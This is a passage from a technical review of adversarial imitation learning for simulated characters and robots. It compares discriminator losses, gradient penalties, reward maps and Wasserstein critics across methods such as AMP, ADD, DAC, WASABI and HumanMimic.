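
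The theoretical argument about value functions applies only partly to PPO. PPO does not follow the slope of a value function, so a jagged value function cannot misdirect the policy in the way Blondé and colleagues describe. But PPO's advantage estimates still depend on predicted returns. A reward with sharp peaks makes those returns hard to predict, and the prediction errors add noise to the policy's updates.

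Neither study measures whether the motion looks like the demonstrations. The true reward of a simulated runner mostly reflects speed and staying upright, and a policy can earn it with an unnatural gait. Orsini and colleagues also found that some of the apparent imitation came from the form of the learned reward. In tasks where longer episodes go with better behaviour, the always-positive reward $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the alternatives, largely because it rewards the agent for surviving. The advantage disappeared once the discriminator was given information about how episodes ended. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a regularizer would prevent unnatural motion.

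### ADD and its single reference point

*Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* (Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test on motion capture, using a method called ADD. Its discriminator receives the difference $\Delta$ between the character's features and those of the clip at the same moment, rather than the character's motion itself. A perfect imitation has a difference of zero in every feature, so the reference class is the single point $\Delta = 0$. All differences that the policy produces belong to the other class.

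ADD is therefore a form of motion tracking. It needs a target frame at every moment, so it cannot freely combine unsorted clips as AMP does. But it does not need the hand-set weights that tracking rewards usually use to balance joint angles, velocities and positions. The discriminator learns the balance and shifts it toward the errors the policy has not yet corrected.

With one reference point, an overconfident discriminator is especially easy to describe. It outputs 1 at zero and 0 everywhere else, so a tiny error earns no more than a fall. Zhang and colleagues use a zero-centered gradient penalty to prevent this, but they compute it on the policy's differences, whereas AMP computes it on the reference data. They compared five versions by tracking error, which is the distance between the character's joints and the clip's:

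| Where the penalty applies | Tracking error |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Much higher; policies often failed to learn |
| On lines between the two classes, with a target slope of 1 | Much higher |
| At the reference point only | Clearly lower, but learning was slower than in the two versions below |
| On the policy's samples only | Among the lowest |
| On both | Among the lowest, with slightly faster learning |

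The third row shows a practical example of the loophole left by a penalty on reference motion. The loophole should be narrower in AMP because AMP has more than one reference point. Zhang and colleagues did not run the five-way comparison on AMP, but their result agrees with what Huang and colleagues found for image generators.

The ADD result also eases the worry that penalizing the discriminator's gradient on the policy's samples would make it flat where the policy needs guidance. This evidently did not happen, probably because the policy's errors come in all sizes. Its samples therefore leave no wide gap between the classes where the discriminator could change steeply without being penalized, so the discriminator's output has to fall gradually as the error grows.

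The failure of the version with a target slope of 1 is harder to interpret because that version changed both where the penalty was applied and the target, and either change could have caused the failure. The result does show that a penalty that works for Wasserstein critics can be nearly useless with another loss and another kind of data.

The penalty may also make position tracking worse. On the running clip, ADD's average position error was 0.165 metres, against 0.013 for DeepMimic, an earlier tracking method with a hand-designed reward. But ADD matched the joint velocities better. Its runner moved its limbs correctly but was in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues suspect the penalty caused this, because the pelvis's position accounts for only three numbers in a long list of differences.

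To lower the score by $c$ in response to an error of size $e$ in each of $n$ features, a linear discriminator needs a slope of $c/(ne)$ in each feature, so the squared length of its gradient is $c^2/(ne^2)$. Reacting to 3 features thus incurs 100 times the penalty of reacting equally strongly to 300. In a separate steering task, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the speed and direction errors by 50 after normalization. By the scaling rule for linear discriminators, this divides the effective penalty on those errors by 2,500.

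ADD fails on some motions despite the penalty. Policies trained on a side flip learned to stand on the ground, and policies trained on a roll lay down and got up again. Both behaviors resemble the AMP character's shuffling in place of a flip, and they look like failures to learn the motion rather than exploitation.

### Penalty settings in use

The settings differ considerably between methods, and even between characters within one paper. In the table, "reference" and "policy" refer to the samples used to compute the penalty.

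| Method and character | Loss | Penalty weight | Reward map | Test of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP (2021), humanoid, dog and T-Rex | Least squares | 10, reference | $\max(0,\,1-0.25(D-1)^2)$ | On or off |
| *ASE* (2022), humanoid | Cross-entropy | 5, reference | $-\log(1-D)$, plus a skill term in pretraining | Inherited |
| ADD (2025), humanoid | Cross-entropy | 1, or 0.1 for climbing, policy | $-\log(1-D)$ | Five versions |
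| ADD (2025), Sony EVAL robot | Cross-entropy | 1, policy | $-\log(1-D)$ | Inherited |
| ADD (2025), Unitree Go1 quadruped | Cross-entropy | 0.1, policy | $-\log(1-D)$ | Inherited |

AMP's formula halves the gradient penalty's weight, so a weight of 10 in AMP gives the same penalty as a weight of 5 in a formula without the half. The two settings are still only partly comparable, because the penalty is combined with a different loss. Cross-entropy has become common again in AMP's successors, and Diwan and colleagues' version of AMP also uses it.

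A gradient penalty weight can carry over poorly from one character to another. For their AMP baselines, Zhang and colleagues used a weight of 5 for the simulated humanoid and 0.1 for the EVAL robot. Their ADD weights varied even more, from 1 for most humanoid clips to 0.001 for a simple two-legged walker whose discriminator receives only three differences as input. The number of features, their scaling and the other training settings also differ between these cases, so the weights do not show which character needs stronger regularization.

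## Least-squares losses and reward clipping

A gradient penalty limits how steeply the discriminator's score can change. The loss determines which scores the discriminator is trained to output, and the reward map converts those scores into rewards for the policy. *AMP* replaced GAIL's cross-entropy loss with a least-squares loss, and its logarithmic reward with one between 0 and 1. Peng and colleagues chose the loss because it had made image generators train more stably. They bounded the reward because earlier reinforcement learning systems commonly did so, not to prevent exploitation.

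### Fixed targets for the discriminator

Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed the loss for image generators. Their discriminator has no sigmoid. It outputs an unrestricted number and learns by regression toward one target for real samples and another for generated ones. With AMP's targets of +1 and −1, it minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^{\mathcal{M}}}\left[(D-1)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}\left[(D+1)^2\right]$$

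The argument for the least-squares loss is that it avoids the flat regions of other losses. Arjovsky and Bottou described the vanishing gradient of $\log(1-D)$. Mao and colleagues point out that $-\log D$ also gives an image generator almost no gradient from samples on the real side of the boundary, even if they are still far from the real data. A squared error is flat only at its target, and its slope grows with the distance from that target.

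The least-squares loss changes the discriminator's training in a similar way. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on a policy transition's logit is proportional to $D$, so it approaches zero as the discriminator becomes confident. The least-squares gradient is $2(D+1)$, which is zero only at −1 and changes sign below it, so training raises a score of −3 as strongly as it lowers a score of +1. In the earlier sigmoid example, training could raise the steepness $k$ forever. With a linear discriminator $D(x) = ax$, reference motion at 1 and 2, and policy motion at −1 and −2, the least-squares loss is lowest at $a = 0.6$. The two policy transitions then score −0.6 and −1.2, so the better one still scores clearly higher.

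A more flexible network can lower the loss further by giving both transitions exactly −1. Least squares keeps correcting policy samples where cross-entropy has stopped, but it corrects all of them toward the same score, so it does not prevent overconfidence. The ideal discriminator shows this too. With AMP's targets it is

$$D^* = \frac{d^{\mathcal{M}} - d^{\pi}}{d^{\mathcal{M}} + d^{\pi}} = 2p - 1$$

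where $p$ is the output of GAIL's ideal classifier. Trained to the end, the two discriminators contain the same information on different scales. Any practical advantage of least squares has to come from what happens before that point.

### The Pearson divergence

Mao and colleagues prove that a generator trained against the ideal least-squares discriminator minimizes a Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence, which in the notation used here is

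$$\int \frac{\left(d^{\mathcal{M}} - d^{\pi}\right)^2}{d^{\mathcal{M}} + d^{\pi}}$$

*AMP* describes this as the divergence between $d^{\mathcal{M}}$ and $d^{\pi}$, but strictly it is the divergence between their sum and $2d^{\pi}$. The proof also requires the generator's target score to be 0, halfway between the discriminator's two targets, whereas AMP's reward is highest at a score of 1. This difference hardly matters in theory, because expanding the square in the proof shows that, with discriminator targets of ±1, changing the generator's target only adds a constant to the divergence.

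The choice of target score may matter in practice. The 2016 paper found that the two choices performed about equally well, but in a longer follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2017) found that aiming for the halfway score gave better images. AMP's reward corresponds to the other choice, although a result on image quality may not carry over to motion.

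The new divergence still has the problem that Arjovsky and Bottou identified. If the two distributions do not overlap, the integral equals 2 however close together they are, just as the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at $\log 2$.

The follow-up also tests a situation similar to AMP's. Mao and colleagues made datasets with very little variety by rendering digits in a few standard fonts, because a discriminator can easily recognize the real samples in such data. A single motion clip has the same property. Training was more stable with least-squares losses than with the usual cross-entropy losses. But these generators received the discriminator's gradient, so the result is only indirect evidence for a policy that receives a reward.

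### What each score pays

AMP converts the score into a style reward with

$$r = \max\left[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2\right]$$

| Score $D$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before clipping | −1.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Style reward | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |

Clipping sets the reward to zero for every score of −1 or lower, and an overconfident discriminator gives nearly all policy motion a score near −1. Without clipping, a transition scored at −1.5 would receive a reward of −0.56 and one at −2 would receive −1.25, so the policy could still learn to prefer the first. Clipping therefore restores a flat region much like the one the least-squares loss was supposed to remove. The effect is worst early in training, when little of the policy's motion scores above −1.

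Clipping also treats errors on the two sides of −1 differently. Suppose one movement always scores −1, while another alternates between −0.8 and −1.2. Their average scores are equal, but the first receives no reward and the second receives an average of 0.095 per step. An untrained policy can therefore collect reward from motion whose discriminator scores fluctuate, even if that motion is no better.

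Scores above 1 also reduce the reward. The ideal least-squares discriminator never exceeds 1, so a score of 3 must be an error, perhaps on unfamiliar motion, and AMP gives it zero reward. Small overshoots barely reduce the reward, since a score of 1.2 still gives a reward of 0.99.

Because the curve peaks at 1, no discriminator error can produce a reward above 1 per step. GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$ has no such limit in theory. Rofunc, an open-source robot learning library that supports both rewards, caps the logarithmic one at about 9.2 by never letting $1-D$ fall below 0.0001. Even then, one step with an extreme score gives as much reward as 13 steps at $D = 0.5$, so a policy could increase its total reward by making a long stretch of motion worse to reach that step. Under AMP's mapping, the highest possible reward for a step is only 1.33 times the reward at a score of 0.

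The cap on the reward does not stop the policy from steadily exploiting a discriminator error. If the discriminator wrongly gives a held pose a score of 1, the policy receives the maximum reward for as long as it holds the pose.

### Other reward maps

Systems with a cross-entropy discriminator have several maps to choose from. In the table, $x$ is the logit, so $D = \text{sigmoid}(x)$.

| Reward map | $x=-3$ | $x=0$ | $x=3$ | Sign |
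|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.05 | 0.69 | 3.05 | Positive |
| $\log D$ | −3.05 | −0.69 | −0.05 | Negative |
| $x$, the raw logit | −3 | 0 | 3 | Either |
| $e^x$ | 0.05 | 1 | 20.1 | Positive |
| $-e^{-x}$ | −20.1 | −1 | −0.05 | Negative |
| $D$ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Positive |

The raw logit equals $\log D - \log(1-D)$ and is the only map here that responds equally to a change at any score. The exponential is the most dangerous map when the discriminator errs in the policy's favour, because a logit of 6 gives a reward of 403, which would outweigh almost anything else in an episode. At low scores the exponential is as flat as $-\log(1-D)$.

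In some respects $\log D$ looks like the best choice, because it distinguishes between low discriminator scores and limits the reward from any exploit to at most 0. Its drawback is that the reward is never positive.

### Rewards for surviving and rewards for falling

Suppose a discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for all motion. With the reward $-\log(1-D)$ and a discount factor of 0.95, a character that stays upright indefinitely has a return of $0.69/0.05 = 13.9$. If it falls after ten steps and the episode ends, the return is only 5.6. With the reward $\log D$, the returns are $-13.9$ for staying upright and $-5.6$ for falling. The character therefore learns to stand under the first reward and to fall under the second, although neither reward contains any information about the reference motion.

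AMP's reward is never negative, so it also favours survival. A discriminator score of 0 at every step would give a return of 15.0 if the character stays upright and 6.0 if it falls after ten steps. This helps when the character should keep walking, but it also strengthens the incentive to shuffle safely when the clip shows a flip.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trained a policy on the one-legged Hopper robot with the discriminator's output fixed at 0.5, so the policy learned from a constant positive reward and no demonstrations. The policy reached a true reward of about 1,000, around a third of the expert's, and outperformed behavioural cloning. A decent benchmark score under $-\log(1-D)$ is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator learned anything useful.

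A positive reward can also do harm when the task is supposed to end. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy moves from state 1 to state 2, goes back, returns to state 2 and only then moves to the goal. Against this second policy, the ideal discriminator outputs 1/2 for the move from state 1 to state 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back. With natural logarithms, these moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are

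$$\text{direct: } 0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 = 1.78$$

$$\text{with the detour: } 0.69 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.69 + 0.99^3 \times 1.10 = 2.44$$

The detour has a higher return because it collects the reward for the first move twice, and the zero reward for going back is not low enough to offset this. The direct route would have the higher return only if the reward for the first move were less than about 2 percent of the reward for the last one.

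The same bias may explain a comparison of all six maps in the table. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein Distance guided Adversarial Imitation Learning with Reward Shape Exploration*, applied them to the score of a Wasserstein critic on three simulated robots. The three positive maps, including the exponential, worked on every robot. The raw score and $\log D$ worked on HalfCheetah but did no better than random actions on the other two robots. The negative exponential worked only on HalfCheetah, and only with a single demonstration. HalfCheetah's episodes normally run for a fixed time, so the policy can't avoid negative rewards by ending an episode early. If falls ended the episodes on the other two robots, survival bias would produce this pattern.

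Their results also show that the reward does not have to be logarithmic. The results are less useful for judging the danger of the exponential, because the researchers measured the true reward and not whether the motion looked like the expert's. In their summary, the researchers write that the raw score suits two of the three tasks, which contradicts their more detailed account.

### Discriminator-Actor-Critic's remedy

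Using the raw logit as the reward does not remove the bias by itself. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognizes the policy's behaviour, so most logits are negative and the policy can increase its return by ending the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues trace the problem to a hidden assumption that every step after an episode ends has zero reward. Whether zero is an improvement depends on the rewards the policy was earning before.

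Their method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), learns this value. When an episode ends, the program adds an imaginary absorbing state, in which the agent then stays forever. One extra input feature marks the state, and all its other features are zero. The program adds the same state to demonstrations that end. The discriminator trains on absorbing states along with everything else, so they receive a reward $r_{\text{abs}}$ of their own, and the return from the last real step $T$ becomes

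$$R_T = r_T + \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{\text{abs}} = r_T + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r_{\text{abs}}$$

If the expert never falls, absorbing states appear only in the policy's data. The discriminator gives them a low score, so with the raw logit as reward, a fall lowers the policy's reward at every later step. If the expert finishes a task, the demonstrations also contain absorbing states, and the policy can gain reward by finishing the task too.

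With a discount factor of 0.99, the formula multiplies $r_{\text{abs}}$ by 99, so an error of 0.1 in $r_{\text{abs}}$ changes the return by 9.9. This sensitivity may be why DAC was much less stable when Kostrikov and colleagues computed the sum directly. They instead trained the value function to estimate the sum from stored transitions.

They tested the remedy on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People had recorded the demonstrations in virtual reality. With $-\log(1-D)$ and no absorbing states, the arm failed completely even with 600 demonstrations, while DAC learned quickly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues caution that other researchers could not fully reproduce DAC's results. The bias itself is better established, because Orsini and colleagues also found it.

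Adding absorbing states to AMP would help little unless its reward map also changed. If no reference clip contains an ending, the ideal discriminator gives the absorbing state a score of −1. AMP's map turns this into a reward of 0, which is what the policy already gets after a fall. Absorbing states would be more useful with $\log D$ or the raw logit as the reward. Both give different rewards to different low scores, and absorbing states would remove the incentive to fall. The program would have to distinguish a fall from the end of a recording, because a clip that stops after three seconds does not show that the actor's movement ended there.

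### Is least squares a good default?

*AMP* does not settle this question, because every version in its ablation kept the least-squares loss.

Younes, Kijak and colleagues (2023) compared the two losses on motion capture in *MAAIP* and preferred cross-entropy. They trained pairs of simulated fighters in boxing and in Qwan Ki Do, a Sino-Vietnamese martial art. One discriminator scored each fighter's own movement, and others scored how a fighter reacted to the opponent. The boxing data consisted of about 15 minutes of single boxers and 3 minutes of pairs. When the researchers switched the discriminators to least squares and used AMP's form of reward, the fighters still performed basic fighting moves, but they interacted less convincingly and repeated the same few sequences more often. Giving the interaction reward more weight did not fix the problem.

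Younes and colleagues suspect that the regression is hard to solve when each fighter's opponent is also changing, but they did not test this explanation. They present the comparison in a video, without measurements. Their cross-entropy version also suffers from mode collapse, though less severely. Still, the result conflicts with the 2017 follow-up by Mao and colleagues, which argues that least squares should make a generator less likely to concentrate on a few kinds of sample.

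The reward map is another possible explanation, because it changed along with the loss. Suppose a policy trained on the earlier clip, which is half crouching and half rolling, rolls only 1 percent of the time. With an ideal discriminator, GAIL's reward is 0.41 for crouching and 3.93 for rolling, and the rolling reward keeps growing as rolling gets rarer. AMP's rewards are 0.56 and 1.00, and its map cannot exceed 1. This limit restrains exploits, but it also weakens the incentive to recover a neglected motion. Advantage normalization may partly offset this effect, but less so when the program adds several rewards together, as it does for the fighters. Training with cross-entropy and a bounded reward would show whether the loss or the map was responsible.

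After comparing both losses on a humanoid that had to dance or walk, Rofunc's maintainers came to the milder conclusion that least squares "seems not necessary". Their evidence is one plot for each task, and their code changes the reward map along with the loss.

Among later AMP-style systems that returned to cross-entropy, only *MAAIP* bases the choice on its own comparison, so the return doesn't necessarily mean that the other systems' designers found cross-entropy better. *ASE* starts from the goal of minimizing the Jensen-Shannon divergence, for which cross-entropy is the natural loss, and its description of the discriminator doesn't explain why it drops least squares.

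## Wasserstein critics

Cross-entropy and least-squares discriminators are trained to give one fixed score to reference motion and another to policy motion, and they can meet that objective without ranking the policy's attempts. A Wasserstein critic, which has no target scores, is trained to widen the gap between the average scores of reference and policy motion, under a limit on how much the score may differ between similar motions. The widest possible gap therefore depends on how far apart the two sets of motion are.

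### The Wasserstein distance and its dual form

Imagine each distribution as a pile of earth. The Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance, is the lowest cost of reshaping one pile into the other, where moving some earth costs its amount times the distance it travels:

$$W(d^{\mathcal{M}}, d^{\pi}) = \min_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\left[\|x-y\|\right]$$

The transport plan $\gamma$ pairs reference motion $x$ with policy motion $y$ and sets how much to move between them. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, proposed this distance as an objective for image generators. Searching through all possible plans is impractical, but a theorem known as Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality gives the same number as a maximum over functions:

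$$W(d^{\mathcal{M}}, d^{\pi}) = \max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{d^{\mathcal{M}}}[D] - \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[D] \qquad \text{with } |D(x)-D(y)| \le \|x-y\| \text{ everywhere}$$

Half of the theorem is easy to check. For any plan, the gap between the average scores equals the average of $D(x)-D(y)$ over the plan's pairs, and the constraint makes this at most the average distance between paired points. So no critic can produce a gap larger than the smallest average distance of any plan. The other half is that the best critic's gap equals this minimum.

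Suppose all reference motion sits at 0 and all policy motion at $-d$. The only transport plan moves all the mass by $d$, so the Wasserstein distance is $d$, and $D(x) = x$ is an optimal critic. As $d$ falls from 20 to 2 to 0.2, the Wasserstein distance falls with it, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at $\log 2$. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same comparison with two parallel lines.

The critic's scores also stay useful far from the data. If the policy produces transitions at −1 and −2, this critic scores them one unit apart, while the steep sigmoid discriminator in the earlier example gave them almost the same GAIL reward. The critic's scores would still be one unit apart at −101 and −102. The raw score is also a natural reward because, with the critic fixed, the policy can narrow the gap only by raising its own average score.

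The Wasserstein distance is computed from distances between feature vectors. Like a gradient penalty, it therefore depends on how the features are scaled, and it does not necessarily match the quality of the motion.

The ideal critic can also be a poor guide close to the solution. Suppose crouching and rolling lie 10 units apart, the recordings contain equal amounts of both, and the policy rolls 49 percent of the time. Only 1 percent of the motion has to change from crouching to rolling, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. Yet the ideal critic scores rolling 10 units above crouching, the largest gap the constraint allows. If the policy rolls 51 percent of the time, the critic scores crouching 10 units higher. GAIL's ideal rewards would differ by only 0.02 in either case. A real critic changes too slowly to flip like this, but the example is consistent with Mescheder and colleagues' finding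 that Gulrajani and colleagues' critic never settles on the Dirac-GAN.

### Enforcing the slope limit

Without the constraint, the gap would have no maximum, because doubling every score doubles it. The exact limit matters less, because if scores may change by $K$ units per unit of distance instead of one, the best critic is $K$ times larger.

Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the limit by clipping every weight of the network to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update. They call this "a clearly terrible way" to do it. With a wide clipping range, the weights take a long time to reach their limits, and with a narrow one, gradients can vanish in a network with many layers. The main alternatives are:

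- a gradient penalty, either one-sided or one-centered, on points between reference and policy samples;
- spectral normalization;
- weight decay, which keeps the weights small but does not aim for any particular slope;
- a penalty on pairs of samples whose scores differ by more than their distance.

Arjovsky and colleagues recommend training the critic as close to its optimum as possible, since a better critic gives a more reliable gradient, and they took five critic steps per generator step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), which trains simulators rather than motion policies, follows the same advice and enforces the Lipschitz constraint softly with a gradient penalty or spectral normalization.

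### An early transfer to imitation learning

Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a critic's score as the reward for an imitation policy. Their critic takes state-action pairs, and they keep its slope in check without computing any gradients with respect to the input. For each pair of an expert sample $x$ and a policy sample $y$, they subtract a penalty from the critic's objective:

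$$\frac{1}{4\varepsilon}\,\max\left(0,\; D(x) - D(y) - \|x-y\|\right)^2$$

The penalty is zero when the two scores differ by no more than the distance between the samples, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ enforces this limit more strictly.

The new method came close to expert performance on nine simulated control tasks with a single expert trajectory of about 50 state-action pairs. GAIL needed more than 80 trajectories on one of the tasks, a reaching arm. On the simulated humanoid, however, the new method got worse with more demonstrations, which the researchers suspect was due to variation in the expert's behaviour.

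They also plotted both learned rewards for the humanoid on a two-dimensional projection of its states and actions. The critic's reward rose smoothly toward the expert's data, while GAIL's was almost constant. The plots are weaker evidence than they look because they show the rewards after training, when a GAIL discriminator should be constant if the policy has matched the expert. Much of the plotted area is also far from the expert's data, and the humanoid may never reach many of those states and actions.

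### WASABI and the hand-carried robot

In *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations*, Li, Vlastelica and colleagues (2022) tested a critic on motion that was especially easy to distinguish from the policy's. Their method is called WASABI, and their robot was Solo 8, a small four-legged research robot with eight motors. A person carried the robot through a leap, a wave-like gait, a stand on its hind legs and a backflip. A motion capture system recorded only the robot's body: its height, its linear and angular velocity, and the direction of gravity relative to it. The researchers recorded each motion 20 times, with 60 to 130 frames per recording.

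The recordings contain no leg movements, so the policy must learn its own. The recorded motions may also be physically impossible for the robot, because a person can hold it up in ways its legs cannot. A classifier could separate such data from the policy's motion throughout training.

The critic minimizes

$$0.5\left(-\mathbb{E}_{d^{\mathcal{M}}}[D] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[D]\right) + 5\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\mathcal{M}}}\left[\|\nabla D\|^2\right]$$

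with weight decay on the network. The gradient penalty is the zero-centered one from *AMP*, measured on reference motion only, so it does not hold the slope to 1, and the critic does not measure the Wasserstein distance exactly. For a linear critic and two points a distance $d$ apart, leaving out weight decay, the loss gives a score gap of $0.05d^2$. AMP's penalized least-squares discriminator gives $2d^2/(d^2+10)$. At $d = 0.2$ both gaps are tiny, at 0.002 and 0.008. At $d = 20$, the critic's gap is 20, while AMP's is 1.95 and can never exceed 2. The two therefore behave similarly for small errors, and the critic has its advantage when the policy is far from the reference.

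A score without bounds is hard to combine with other rewards, such as penalties on large motor torques. Li and colleagues therefore keep a running mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the critic's scores and use

$$r = \frac{D - \hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

Normalization turns scores of −10 and −20, which have a mean of −15 and a standard deviation of 5, into +1 and −1. It keeps the order of the scores and their relative spacing, so it has no flat region. It also keeps the average reward near zero however good the policy is, so the average reward in the training log does not indicate whether the imitation is improving. The running statistics may also lag behind the critic, a problem Blondé and colleagues suspected in their normalized returns.

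About half of the rewards are now negative, so the robot can again benefit from falling early. Li and colleagues prevent this by penalizing the robot when its body hits the ground. If the rewards follow a bell curve, fewer than one in 10,000 is below −5. A reward of −5 at every future step, with a discount factor of 0.99, adds up to $-5/(1-0.99) = -500$, which they use as the penalty. Crashing is then almost always worse than continuing, however badly the robot moves.

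### The comparison with least squares

The researchers compared WASABI with a least-squares version that used AMP's loss and reward map. Unlike AMP, this version has no task reward, and it cannot start episodes from frames of the recordings because they contain no joint angles. They ran both methods with five random seeds. The table gives the distance between the learned and demonstrated body trajectories after aligning them in time, with the standard deviation. Lower distances are better, and distances for different motions are not comparable.

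| Motion | WASABI | Least squares | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 132 ± 16 | 155 ± 18 | 216 |
| Wave | 247 ± 12 | 231 ± 6 | 460 |
| Stand-up | 351 ± 89 | 678 ± 7 | 494 |
| Backflip | 477 ± 57 | 814 ± 20 | 878 |

WASABI and the least-squares method scored similarly on the leap and the wave. On the backflip, the least-squares policy did little better than a robot that stands still, and on the stand-up it did clearly worse. WASABI learned both motions. Its backflip also worked on the physical robot, with a distance of 504. Its stand-up did not, but neither did a stand-up policy trained on a hand-written reward.

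In a second test, the demonstrations came from simulated experts trained on hand-written rewards, so the motion was physically possible and the researchers had an independent measure of success. With the same body-only input, WASABI scored 0.36 on the backflip, against 0.12 for least squares and 0.77 for the expert. On the stand-up, WASABI scored 1.54, least squares 1.07 and the expert 2.24. The paper describes WASABI's policies as comparable to the experts, but its backflip policy earned less than half of the expert's reward. The test shows that the critic's advantage did not depend on physically impossible demonstrations. When the discriminator also received the joint angles and velocities, the least-squares policies did even worse, scoring 0.06 on the backflip and 0.44 on the stand-up. This fits the idea that extra input makes a discriminator overconfident.

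Li and colleagues also drew heat maps of the backflip rewards over the body's height and pitch rate (how fast it tips forwards or backwards). WASABI's reward was high along the demonstrated trajectories and lower elsewhere, while the least-squares reward was almost uniform. Li and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the way AMP clips low scores. The maps are consistent with this explanation but cannot prove it, because a critic also gets more policy samples near the demonstrations once its policy has learned to flip.

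### How much of the difference comes from the loss

The two versions differed in optimizer and learning rate as well as loss. The least-squares discriminator trained with plain stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ on the hand-carried motions. The critic trained with RMSprop, which rescales each weight's gradient, at $10^{-7}$ or $5 \times 10^{-8}$. The rates are not directly comparable across optimizers, but a slow-learning discriminator also made training without regularization work for Orsini and colleagues.

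On the backflip, the critic received 16 consecutive observations and the least-squares discriminator received two. The imitation reward had a weight of 4 for WASABI and 0.8 for least squares, although WASABI's reward already varied over a wider range. The researchers tuned the learning rates, input length and reward weight for each task, so the table compares two tuned systems. This is a fair way to choose between them but does not isolate the effect of the loss.

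Some tasks allow a cleaner comparison. On the wave, both methods used the same input length, reward weight and initial policy learning rate, and least squares did slightly better. But the wave is one of the easier motions, so saturation may not have been a problem there. On the backflip with simulated demonstrations and full joint information, the reward weights were equal and the least-squares discriminator had the longer input, eight observations against two. WASABI still did better, with 0.28 against 0.06. So input length and reward weight cannot explain all of its advantage, but the optimizer and learning rates still might.

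The reward map changed along with the loss in every comparison. Testing a least-squares discriminator with normalized rather than clipped scores would show which of the two matters, but Li and colleagues did not do this. They consider least squares suitable for adding a style to motion the robot can already achieve, and the critic better for agile motion that at first seems beyond the robot's ability.

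### HumanMimic and the tiptoe gait

In *HumanMimic*, Tang, Hiraoka and colleagues (2023) had trouble with the unbounded score itself. They trained a simulated full-size humanoid, JAXON, to follow speed commands from 0 to 5 metres per second, using 42.6 seconds of reference data that covered standing, squat walking, normal walking and running. Their first critic used the Wasserstein loss with Gulrajani and colleagues' gradient penalty. Early in training, its scores for the policy's motion quickly fell to large negative values, the style reward dropped to almost zero, and the policy failed to learn natural motion.

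The critic caused only part of the problem. The style reward was $e^{D}$, which is as flat at low scores as GAIL's reward, so it reintroduced the saturation that the critic was meant to prevent.

Tang and colleagues kept the exponential and changed the loss, putting each score through a hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{d^{\mathcal{M}}}\left[\tanh(\eta D)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}\left[\tanh(\eta D)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0, \|\nabla D(\hat{x})\| - 1\right)^2\right]$$

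They recommend values of $\eta$ between 0.1 and 0.5. At $\eta = 0.5$, a score of −4 already gives a hyperbolic tangent of −0.96, so lowering the score further barely improves the critic's objective. The bound is soft because the score can still go lower.

The researchers compared three losses with the same settings and random seed. With the plain Wasserstein loss, the reward fluctuated widely and training failed. With cross-entropy, the discriminator's output stayed between 0 and 1 but fluctuated widely within that range, and the robot learned only to walk on tiptoe in a posture close to standing. With the bounded Wasserstein loss, the reward fluctuated least, and the robot learned to stand, walk, run and switch smoothly between them.

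This comparison used only one training run for each of the three losses, so it cannot separate the effect of the loss from chance. The runs shared the same settings, which may suit one loss better than another. The comparison also left out least squares, the loss AMP uses. A reward that fluctuates less is not necessarily better, since a constant reward would not fluctuate at all. The gaits are better evidence than the reward curves, but there is only one example of the failure.

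Tang and colleagues describe the tiptoe gait as mode collapse. The policy may have settled near the standing clip because running was too hard to discover, or because the discriminator mistakenly gave tiptoeing a high score. Only in the second case would the policy be exploiting the discriminator, and a plot of the average reward during training cannot show which case occurred.

### Critics on later humanoid robots

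The bounded critic has since worked on a real robot. In *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) used it to train the Booster T1, a humanoid 1.2 metres tall, on 76 seconds of walking and 30 seconds of kicking. Their controller was part of the system that won the adult-size humanoid league at RoboCup 2025. The physical robot never fell in their own kicking tests.

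This success again shows that the method is useful, but we can learn little from it about how much the critic contributed. Wang and colleagues also trained separate value functions for the task rewards and for the style and other auxiliary rewards, and normalized the two sets of advantages separately. This stops a large task reward from outweighing the style reward, whatever loss the discriminator uses. They added a loss term for symmetric movement so that the robot would learn to kick with both feet, which suggests they did not rely on the critic alone to prevent mode collapse.

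*Think on your feet* (2025), a paper on humanoid walking, uses a related loss, the Wasserstein divergence, also to produce more varied motion. Li and colleagues' survey lists WASABI and HumanMimic as remedies for saturation, but it is not independent support because it has the same first author as WASABI.

### What a bound on the score costs

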